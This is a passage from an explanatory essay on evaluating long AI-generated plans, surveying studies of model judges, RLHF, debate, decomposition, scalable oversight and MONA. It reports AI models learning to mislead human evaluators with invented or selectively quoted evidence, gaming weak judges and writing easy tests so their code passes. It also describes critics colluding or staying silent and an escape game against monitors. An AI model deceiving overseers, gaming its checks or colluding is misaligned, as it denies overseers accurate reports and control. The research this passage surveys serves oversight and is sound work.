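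In the normal-error calculation used earlier for the winner of a search, a correlation of 0.17 means that errors are nearly six times as large as the differences in true value. The best-rated of 800 plans would then be only about half a standard deviation better than the average plan, whereas a perfect judge would find one 3.18 standard deviations better. But the correlation comes from only 24 ideas, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.54. The final scores are also the opinions of a few reviewers, and random errors in them would make the early scores look less informative than they were.

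The reviewers' comments suggest why the early scores were so poor. When reviewers had only the idea to read, they often assumed that the method would work and rated how interesting it would then be. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Once they had results, almost all considered how well the method performed. They also pointed out missing comparisons, high computing costs and unsuitable measures of success, which they had rarely mentioned before. Similarly, an engineer who reads that an embankment will be ready in 14 months may assess what it would protect without asking whether any contractor could build it in that time.

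Some AI-generated ideas were attractive partly because they proposed impractical work. One called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out replaced these raters with a model judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer listed the lack of human evaluation as a weakness. Researchers made this substitution for six AI-generated ideas and no human ones. Leaving these six out didn't change the conclusions, so they explain only a small part of the drop. Another AI-generated idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist.

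The study covers one narrow kind of idea, which a researcher could carry out within three months, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. Newer models may propose fewer impractical things. The study is also weak evidence about plans that take years, although it seems unlikely that experts would predict the outcomes of those plans better. Si and colleagues suggest training models on the results of past projects to predict which ideas will work, and river authorities could try the same if they kept records of old flood programmes and their results.

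### Agreement about business plans

Studies of business strategy come closer to strategic planning, but they mostly compare judges with one another. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) took ten applications to a European startup accelerator, a programme that gives new companies money and advice. They gave GPT-3.5 the entrepreneur's description of the problem from each application and had it write the solution, the market analysis and the plan for reaching customers. They also had a language model correct spelling and grammar in the original applications so that writing mistakes wouldn't affect the comparison.

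They then asked 250 people with investing experience to rate ten plans each. Every investor saw either the human or the AI version of each plan, without being told which. The AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, and investors were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for the accelerator. The advantage came from applications the accelerator had rejected, where the AI versions scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the human ones. For applications it had accepted, the two versions scored about the same.

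Higher ratings do not show that the AI plans would have made better companies. Si and colleagues also found that experts preferred AI ideas on paper, but that preference disappeared once the ideas were carried out. As evidence that the investors' ratings were informative, Csaszar and colleagues note that investors rated the applications the accelerator accepted about 0.55 standard deviations above those it rejected. However, the accelerator's staff had also judged the companies in advance, so the gap shows only that two groups of experts agreed.

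In a second study, Csaszar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge 138 plans of about 1,500 words each from a startup competition. Three to five investors had scored each plan, and GPT-3.5 scored each one three times using the same criteria. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' averages.

That is high compared with the agreement between individual investors, which was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If any two investors agree to that extent, one investor's scores would correlate at about 0.38 with the average of four others, and the averages of two separate panels of four would correlate at about 0.57. By this calculation, GPT-3.5 matched the panel better than another single investor would have, and almost as well as a second panel. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so current models may do better.

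Among the criteria, agreement was strongest for the financial plan (0.57) and weakest for how innovative the proposal was (0.21). Shin and colleagues, cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), found a similar weakness in model-written reviews of scientific papers, which focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty compared with expert reviews. An evolutionary search that used such a model as its judge could undervalue its most unusual plans.

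Csaszar and colleagues conclude that expert appraisal may no longer be a bottleneck, and suggest using AI for the first round of such competitions. This is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the investors' choices at lower cost. If the aim is to find the companies that will succeed, the case for using AI also depends on how well investors predict success, which the study did not measure.

### Pooling the verdicts of several models

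A single language model's evaluation of a plan can change with the wording of the prompt. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) compared rankings by language models with rankings by human experts in two studies, one of 60 AI-generated business models and one of 60 that people had submitted to a competition. They varied the language model, the role it was told to play and the wording of the prompt. The individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but the pooled rankings tended to resemble the experts'.

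Pooling evaluations, like averaging several simulators, doesn't remove errors that they all share. If the experts make the same errors, pooling can make the models agree with the experts without making the models' judgments much more accurate.

Suppose the true values of flood programmes have a standard deviation of 1. Experts and models also respond to the persuasiveness of the write-up, which has a standard deviation of 2 and is unrelated to true value. Each judge adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of one model and one expert would then have a correlation of 0.83, but either judge's scores would have a correlation of only 0.41 with true value. Averaging the scores of many models would raise their correlation with the expert's scores to 0.91, but their correlation with true value to only 0.45.

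The business studies cannot show how much of the agreement they found is of this kind. To find out, researchers would have to follow the companies for several years, and even then they would learn little about companies that never received funding.

### Fatigue in interactive evolution

The investors rated ten plans each, and Si and colleagues gave each reviewer between two and five projects, far fewer than an evolutionary search produces. In interactive evolution, a person scores the candidates instead of a program. The method grew out of work by the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 bred insect-like drawings on a computer by repeatedly choosing the ones he liked. Others have used it for images, music and the fitting of hearing aids, where the user's judgement defines success.

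Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on the method and named user fatigue as its main remaining problem. People usually stop after 10 or 20 generations at most. The population also has to be small. Images must all fit on one screen, and sounds or films, which play one after another, are limited by how many the user can remember. One image program shows 20 pictures per generation, so a user who lasts 20 generations sees 400. Mind Evolution can generate twice as many candidates for one travel problem, even though a picture takes only seconds to judge.

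People's ratings also drift during a session, as their tastes and standards change. This seems to do little harm, since the search still worked well in simulations that used measured human fluctuations. Takagi adds that the search doesn't need to find an exact optimum, because users can't tell very similar results apart and are content with any of them. A flood authority is in a worse position, because programmes that look similar on paper can perform very differently.

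In a computer graphics experiment, participants adjusted three lights to give a figure a particular mood, either by hand or by interactive evolution, in which they chose among evolved candidates. Evolution helped people with little or no experience but gave experienced designers no significant advantage, since they already knew how to get the effect they wanted. Both groups could see whether a picture had the right mood, but an inexperienced official may be unable to recognise a good strategic plan, let alone write one.

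Much of the later research aims to reduce the number of judgements a person must make. One method trains a surrogate model on some of the user's ratings to learn their preferences and predict the remaining ratings. *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, by Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, describes another method, which keeps a large population but shows the user only a few members every few generations and asks them to pick a favourite. This required a tenth as many evaluations as a standard interactive search with a small population.

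### Showing an operator only the best plan

A simulator can do most of the scoring of plans, and a person can step in occasionally. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation for Strategy Discovery in Multi-Phase Operations* (2023) describes a system for operations with several phases, in which the resources left for one phase depend on how the earlier ones went. After a set number of generations, the operator sees the plan with the highest simulated score. They can lock the strategy for any phase, so that evolution changes only the others, and can suggest alternatives for the search to develop.

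Each plan states its resources as proportions, such as half of whatever remains, because nobody knows in advance what will be left for the later phases. The researchers tried the system on a three-phase scenario from a strategy game and compared its strategies with those made by people alone and by evolution alone. They call the results promising because combining people and evolution could find an optimum earlier.

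This would greatly reduce reading time. If the river authority ran 200 generations and an engineer read the best programme after every ten, the engineer would read only 20 programmes, which would take 40 hours. Fixing phases also shrinks the search, since settling the dates of ten of the 30 projects would divide the number of possible programmes by about 26 billion.

An engineer who sees only the top-scoring plan sees the one most likely to have benefited from an error in the simulator. An experienced engineer might spot the error and steer the search away from it, but one who misses it might lock in the faulty phase, and every later plan would then contain the fault. Showing a few lower-scoring plans as well would make an unusual feature of the top plan easier to notice. Locking in an early phase can also rule out good plans that need a different start, so it makes sense to let the engineer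 undo it.

### Training on approval made wrong answers more convincing

Selecting plans that reviewers approve of can also make the reviewers less accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model based on people's ratings.

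In one task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on their own tests.

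For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of this kind of argument and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests. Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed the share of outputs that were correct.

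| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before training | After training | All judgements that were mistaken, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

With the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

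After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented or selectively quoted evidence that evaluators found convincing, although nobody had told it to mislead anyone. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Many passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model's answers improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

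These results matter for evolutionary search because the model was trained against an automatic substitute for the human evaluators, yet the evaluators still passed more of its bad programs. A search that scores plans with a model judge could also find plans that both the judge and the engineers overrate, and a final human reading would then catch fewer of the faults. Suppose that 10 per cent of plans are good and reviewers pass 90 per cent of those. If the share of bad plans they pass rose from 30 to 48 per cent, as it did for the programs, the share of passing plans that are good would fall from 25 to 17 per cent.

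The experiment also bears on the dispute between Christiano and Wentworth. Wentworth had argued that verification is hardest when candidates have been selected for passing it, and here such selection did raise the error rate. Christiano's remedy is to reject anything unclear. Evaluators could do that by giving a confidence of 50 per cent, which counted as not approving, but the payments discouraged it. On the questions, training increased the number of wrong answers that evaluators approved with complete confidence, which rejecting unclear work would not catch.

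The language models had only seven billion parameters, the time limits were short, and no AI system helped the evaluators look for faults. Experts with several hours might do much better. But a larger model could be more persuasive, and two hours is also a short time to evaluate a 40-page flood programme. Evolution changes the plans but not the model that writes them, so the effect might be weaker than in training.

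Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. Probes had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but the probe did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval.

### Biases of model judges

Fatigue doesn't affect model judges, but they have consistent biases. When comparing two short answers, they often choose the first one, the longer one, or one they generated. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites Bavaresco and colleagues, who found that the quality of model judges varies greatly between tasks, so researchers need to check them against human judgements on each task. A judge that works well on chat answers may therefore be poor at judging flood programmes.

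In an evolutionary search, a judge's preference for the plan it reads first does little harm if the program randomizes the order. Preferences for length and style do more harm, because new plans inherit both from their parents. If a judge added a tenth of a point for every page regardless of content, a line of plans that grew from 40 pages to 60 would gain two points without improving. An expert would also need an extra hour to read each 60-page plan.

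Language models trained on such scores show the same pattern. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model using a reward model built from votes on a question-and-answer website. The trained model produced longer answers of lower quality.

Planners can test whether a judge prefers longer plans by padding some plans with repetition and checking whether their scores rise. They can test whether a model prefers its own style by having a second model rewrite a plan without changing its content, then comparing the scores of the two versions. The style test matters most when the same model writes and judges the plans, because a preference for its own style would move each generation further towards that model's habits.

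Comparing a language model's ratings with human ratings won't reveal every bias, because people share some of them. According to studies that Wen and colleagues cite, people tend to approve flawed answers that are wordy, confident or flattering.

### Longer plans and plans with more steps

None of these experiments varied the length of what people judged, so they don't show how quickly expert error grows as a plan gets longer. The business plans were about 1,500 words, and Wen and colleagues used passages of roughly 5,000 tokens with a fixed time limit. A direct test would put the same kinds of fault into plans of 5, 10, 20 and 40 pages, give experts the same time per page, and count the faults they find. Some of the faults should be contradictions between distant pages, since extra length would make these the hardest to find.

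Judges can be expected to make larger errors on plans with more steps, partly because small errors about each step compound. Suppose every step must succeed, each has an independent 97 per cent chance of doing so, and a judge believes the chance is 99 per cent. For a plan with ten steps, the judge would expect a 90 per cent chance of success when the true figure is 74 per cent. For 30 steps, the judge would expect 74 per cent when the true figure is 40 per cent. A reviewer checking the steps one at a time would not notice an error of two percentage points in each.

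## Splitting a plan into parts and having AIs argue over it

A reviewer who can't judge a 40-page plan as a whole may still be able to judge its parts. In decomposition, a person or an AI system breaks the question "Is this plan good?" into smaller questions whose answers would help settle it. People or models then answer these, further splitting any that are still too hard. A final reviewer combines the answers without reading all the work behind them.

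For the flood programme, the first questions might be whether each of the 30 projects would work, whether the authority can afford them all, and whether the town would stay dry if they all worked. The question about a pumping station could then be split into questions about its pumps, power supply and land.

### Summarising books piece by piece

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tested decomposition at OpenAI on texts too long for the evaluators to read. The books were mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. The model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into chunks, and the model reduced each chunk to between a fifth and a tenth of its length. The model then summarised the joined summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book.

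People trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two summaries. They checked each summary only against the text it summarized, which was either a passage of the book or a set of summaries from the level below. Each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if they had read the whole book first.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 per cent scored 5, but on average they were well below summaries written by people. The whole-book summaries also got much lower ratings than the individual pieces. Wu and colleagues explain that errors at each level carry over into the next. The final reviewer of a plan could likewise combine 30 sensible-looking reports into a wrong verdict.

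Some mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build up through small details, each too minor for any chapter summary to mention. Current models can read a whole novel at once, which removes some of these problems for the model but not for a person who reads only the summaries. With this method, though, that person can trace a doubtful statement down through the levels of summary to the original text.

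### Three projects and two crews

Suppose three of the flood projects each need a piling crew for all of year four, but the region has only two. An engineer who reviews any one project finds a crew available and passes it. If a programme passes when all its parts do, this one passes, although nobody can build it on time.

Comparing the projects in pairs doesn't reveal the conflict, because two crews are enough for any two projects. There are 4,060 possible groups of three, and other conflicts might involve four or more projects. A summary is also likely to omit the crew, since it is a minor item in each project and matters only when someone adds up what all three need.

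To catch the conflict, each project review has to report which shared resources the project would use and how much of each, as well as whether the project would work. A program can then check whether total demand for each resource exceeds supply in any year. Twelve resources over ten years require 120 sums, which a program can do instantly.

Adding up demand for shared resources doesn't show how projects change one another's results. An upstream embankment may push more water towards a downstream one that was adequate until then, and the only way to find out is to simulate them together. The decomposition therefore needs at least one question about the whole system, and another about whether the list of shared resources is complete. That last question is the hardest to answer, because nobody adds up demand for an unlisted resource. The authority could partly test its procedure by planting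 conflicts in copies of a programme and counting how many the reviewers find.

More questions also bring more false alarms. With 150 questions per programme and a 2 per cent chance of a wrongly negative answer to each, 95 per cent of faultless programmes will get at least one such answer. So it makes sense to treat a negative answer as a reason to look again rather than to reject the programme.

### Debate

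Most of the 150 answers would be routine, and a reviewer would save a lot of time by looking only at the one on which the plan fails. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that a second AI could find it. Two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The debate is zero-sum, and a judge picks as the winner whichever AI said the most that was true and useful. When an answer is too long for the judge to read, the debaters can show small parts of it.

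One AI might defend a flood programme, for example, while the other objects that three projects each need a piling crew in year four and only two crews are available. The first replies that the authority can hire a third crew from the next county. The second produces that crew's contract, which commits the crew elsewhere until year five. The judge then has to read one contract instead of 40 pages. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that debate resembles decomposition, since both reduce a large question to a claim that a person can easily check. However, a debate follows only one branch of the tree of questions.

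Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as a claim to test. It also requires judges to accept that one unanswered flaw loses the debate, however good the other arguments were. That rule suits a plan with a fatal fault better than a plan whose case rests on many pieces of weak evidence. In the latter case, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece.

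### What a simple judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how much a limited judge could learn from perfect debaters. A judge that is a fast algorithm, H, can answer the questions in P on its own. If one AI supplies evidence x for the judge to check, the judge can answer NP questions, which ask whether there is an x that H accepts. If a second AI can reply with y, the question becomes whether there is an x that H accepts whatever y is, and each further turn allows harder questions. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE, including Bylander's problem of deciding whether any plan exists.

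Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose an AI claims there are 78,500. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and since its total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong too. Its opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the first AI has to divide that half again. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge checks that number, and the first AI loses. The judge has caught a small error in a very large count with a few additions and one test.

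The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistake at the last step. The halving method also fails for simulations that involve chance. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that can handle chance and that an honest AI can win with a feasible amount of computing, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. But a debater has to write out its whole argument in a form that people could judge. A flood planner would need to document every calculation fully enough to answer any reasonable objection in advance.

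In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues used a judge program that received only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. Two players with access to the whole image then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge picked the true digit 88.9 per cent of the time, partly because it now had to choose between two digits instead of ten. When the dishonest player didn't have to commit to one false digit and won if the judge picked any of the nine wrong ones, the honest player won 74.4 per cent of the time.

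### Obfuscated arguments

The PSPACE theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. With ordinary computing power, a dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that neither side can find which part is false.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test proves that the number isn't prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. A dishonest AI can claim that the number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. Its opponent knows that one of the ranges does contain a factor but can't tell which, and loses if it picks the wrong one.

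Similarly, a flood planner might claim that the defences would hold in each of a million classes of storm. A critic could have good statistical grounds for thinking that they would fail in at least one class, but no way to find it. Barnes described this problem in 2020 after it came up in OpenAI's experiments with human debaters, who argued mostly over simple but counterintuitive physics questions.

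### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing the opponent's task from finding the false part of a claim to estimating the probability that each part is true. One AI, the prover, still divides its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each part, and the prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this at each level, and at the end a person judges one small claim. If the prover was right about the direction of the error, it gains an amount that depends on the size of the error.

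Suppose one AI, the prover, splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither it nor the other AI, the estimator, knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks a part at random and says 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator can still say that the original claim is false, because it knows that one of the parts is false.

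By the main theorem, an honest estimator can match any dishonest prover if it has a moderate multiple of the prover's computing power. For an honest prover to win, it must also be able to answer every question its decomposition raises, and its argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if changing the probability of each part by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε.

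Some plans meet the second condition much better than others. If a flood programme works only when all 30 of its projects do, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the programme's chance of failing could be as high as 30 per cent, so ρ is 30. If the programme works whenever any 25 of the 30 do, it fails only when at least six projects fail together, and its chance of failing is at most 5 per cent, so ρ is 5. The method takes less work than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts at each level, so a plan with slack is easier to defend in such a debate than one in which every part has to succeed.

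The estimator can defeat a correct argument if it is unstable, so the method would reject some good plans. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is right when people make the final judgements, because nobody should trust a conclusion that depends on the exact values of many rough estimates. But an authority may have no choice but to rely on such an argument, because a tidal barrier can't do without its foundations, gates or power supply.

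The amount of computing the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of parts at each level, so a planner would have to divide 30 projects into small groups over several levels. The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem false as stated. Three of its authors found and corrected the mistake, and the revised version is dated July 2026. The theorems are about ideal debaters and do not show whether real arguments about plans are stable or whether the person at the end judges correctly.

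### Experiments with hidden evidence

Many experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI or person argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters or the consultant could read. Judges were more accurate with debate between skilled people than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the mistakes under consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

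*Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, a 2024 paper by Akbir Khan and colleagues, used language models as debaters in a similar task. Weaker models that judged the debates reached 76 per cent accuracy, compared with 48 per cent without help, and human judges reached 88 per cent, compared with 60 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

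The benefit of debate shrinks when the judge can see everything the debaters can see. In another 2024 paper, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate in this setting beat consultancy but did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Debate beat consultancy partly because the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time.

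Which result applies to a plan depends on why people can't judge it. An engineer with a 4,000-page programme is much like a judge who can't see the passage, so a critic who points to the right two pages could help a great deal. If the difficulty is predicting what upstream districts will do, no page has the answer, and the weaker results are the better guide.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried to find out why results vary so much. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judge's accuracy, with right and wrong solutions weighted equally, by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy. Most of the gain came from a drop of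 7 to 10 points in the false positive rate. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an authority could test for both conditions on small plans with known faults before relying on a critic.

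Elasky and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from adding rounds of rebuttal after a single critique. A search with hundreds of candidates can therefore get most of the benefit with one extra model call per plan. But the critic in these experiments could point to a test case that a program failed, and few objections to a strategic plan are as easy to confirm.

People seem to gain from debate as well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. They arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, where guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Consultancy did not improve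 accuracy. The accuracy of weighted votes by groups of judges rose more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

When models acted as judges in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Larger panels of models did not significantly improve accuracy. In panels of similar models, a minority that began with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority that began with the wrong one.

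Debaters can also win by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, rewrote one side of AI debates about detective stories to use tricks such as jargon, extra length and logical fallacies. This moved the verdicts of 369 people towards the rewritten side by 8.6 points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

Some judges may do better if the AIs cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step and show the judge what they had agreed on. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3 per cent for the weakest judges and lowered it by about 3 per cent for stronger ones. A weak judge can follow an argument both models accept more easily than a contested one, but has less protection if both models are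 wrong.

### Debate under selection

None of these experiments selected arguments for their ability to persuade the particular judge, whereas an evolutionary search does so in every generation. The nearest evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge's verdicts were the only measure of success in training, but the researchers knew the right answers and could see when the judge was wrong.

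Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. When the model also had to act as a critic and attack its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7 per cent against 72.6 without it, and training with an exact answer checker reached 77.3. Steady accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because planners who don't know the right answers can't tell when a search has begun to go wrong and should be stopped.

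The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early trials without this limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to normally end this way unless someone restricts the players. In similar work by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the critic again learned to win with spurious objections. A river authority that evolved plans and critics together could produce critics that can make any programme look bad. A word limit would help, but 150 words may be too few to explain how three contracts conflict.

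### How oversight changes with the gap in capability

Planners will often want help from AI systems that are more capable than the ones they trust to check them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the size of that gap affects the checker's success in four games. In one, a judge hears a debate. In the others, a model looks for a hidden fault in a program, a group tries to identify a secret enemy among its members, and a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company. The researchers rated models' general ability on the Elo scale, on which a gap of 400 points means the stronger side should win about ten times out of eleven.

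They also studied oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and so on up to the strongest. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose a single check across the whole gap between the trusted model and the strongest works 30 per cent of the time. If a check across half the gap works 60 per cent of the time, two stages succeed 36 per cent of the time, so the extra stage helps. If a half-gap check works only 50 per cent of the time, two stages succeed 25 per cent of the time, which is worse than the single check.

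These are the estimated success rates for a gap of 400 points, using the best number of stages:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden fault in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time, while a random player would almost never win any of the others. More encouragingly, on most of the question sets, better judges succeeded more often while stronger debaters gained little. Strong models gained much more from their ability when hiding faults in code, mainly because they more often produced faults that worked.

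Engels and colleagues got these percentages by fitting lines to the results of games between existing models, which were instructed to play the villain. The percentages are little guide to the exact odds for a flood programme. They do suggest that success falls as the gap grows, and that how fast it falls depends heavily on the task, so an authority would have to measure the rate for plans.

### Separate proposers, critics and implementers

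Drexler's open agency model, a precursor of Dalrymple's architecture, divides planning and execution among many systems. Drexler contrasts it with a single AI that forms a plan internally and carries it out. Several generative models propose plans, and people discard most of them. Different critics help compare the rest, and other systems each carry out a limited task with a budget and a deadline. Separate monitors report on progress, and people revise the plan as the work proceeds.

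An evolutionary search could fill the first role. Dividing the work also makes plans open to inspection, because the systems that carry out a plan have to be able to read it. Drexler adds that people can reject a plan just because its explanation is poor. But a crew's scheduling system that sees only its own task can't flag a conflict elsewhere, just as the engineer who reviews one project can't.

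Drexler allows the same powerful AI to fill any or all of the roles in the model. That weakens the protection, because critics that are copies of one AI would probably miss many of the same faults.

Critics could also stay silent on purpose. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their debate game assumes two real opponents, and that advanced AIs might work together to deceive the judge. One reply is that debate discourages this, because a debater that lets a false claim pass gives up a win. This holds only if the AI wants to win. An AI with another aim, such as getting a particular kind of plan approved, might accept the loss.

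Evidence on this is thin. In experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the same model argued both sides of a debate, and the two sides still opposed each other when instructed or rewarded to do so. Kenton and colleagues also found that training rewards overcame prompts to misbehave. But a model that follows a bad instruction is easier to correct than one with a hidden aim of its own.

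An authority can make collusion harder by using critics from different developers, keeping them from communicating, and rewarding each for faults that an engineer confirms. It can also add programmes with known faults to the queue and check which critics fail to report them. Capable critics might recognise the planted faults and report only those, so planted faults need to look like the ones the search produces.

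### Approving steps by foresight

A system trained on outcome scores can learn to set up cheating in advance. Suppose a flood programme moves the river gauges to higher ground in year one, and the measured flood level falls in year six. A search that scores the whole programme by its gauge readings will keep that step, even if nobody understands why it improves the score.

*MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a 2025 paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a form of reinforcement learning that avoids this. Ordinary training rewards each step for everything that follows from it, while MONA rewards a step only for an overseer's judgement at the time of how useful it is likely to be. The overseer thinks ahead, but the AI has no incentive to set up a later reward that the overseer doesn't foresee. An engineer who saw no good reason to move the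 gauges would give that step a low score, however the readings changed afterwards.

In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write easy tests, which its programs then passed. With MONA, the program's success no longer affected the reward for the tests, and the model did not learn to write easy ones. This did not depend on the overseer being able to detect the cheating.

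MONA's drawback is that the AI can't learn a long strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. If buying land early brings no benefit until year nine, the AI will learn to do it only if the overseer can see its value. Supporters can reply that an authority may not want to carry out steps that no engineer can justify. The optimizer's curse also remains if the authority generates hundreds of versions of the year-one works and keeps the one its engineers like best.

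### Forecasting a later judgement

Ozzie Gooen, who develops forecasting software, has suggested scoring strategies by predicting how a better-informed judge would rate them. An AI or a person proposes a strategy today, and everyone agrees that the most trusted AI evaluator available in ten years will rate it on a numerical scale. Forecasting systems predict that rating now, and their predictions serve as the score. People could instead agree to wait until an evaluator reaches a certain standard, rather than fixing a date.

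The forecasters need a reason to be honest. If their penalty is the square of their error, they do best by reporting the average of what they expect. A forecaster who thinks a programme is equally likely to get 2 or 8 has an expected penalty of 9 for predicting 5 and 18 for predicting 8. The later evaluator can rate just a random few of the 800 flood programmes, as long as the forecasters don't know in advance which ones.

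Unlike a real trial, this can judge programmes that nobody built. The later evaluator can also avoid rewarding luck, because with a better model of the river it could work out how a programme would have fared in other weather.

The forecasts are still a learned evaluator, and a search can find programmes for which they are too high. The authority would also have to wait ten years to learn how accurate they were, which is far too slow to correct them during a search. It could instead have forecasters predict what an engineer would conclude after a week's study, then pay for that study on a few programmes chosen at random and some that the search ranks highest. Within weeks it would learn how well the forecasters predicted the engineer's conclusions, but not whether those conclusions were right.

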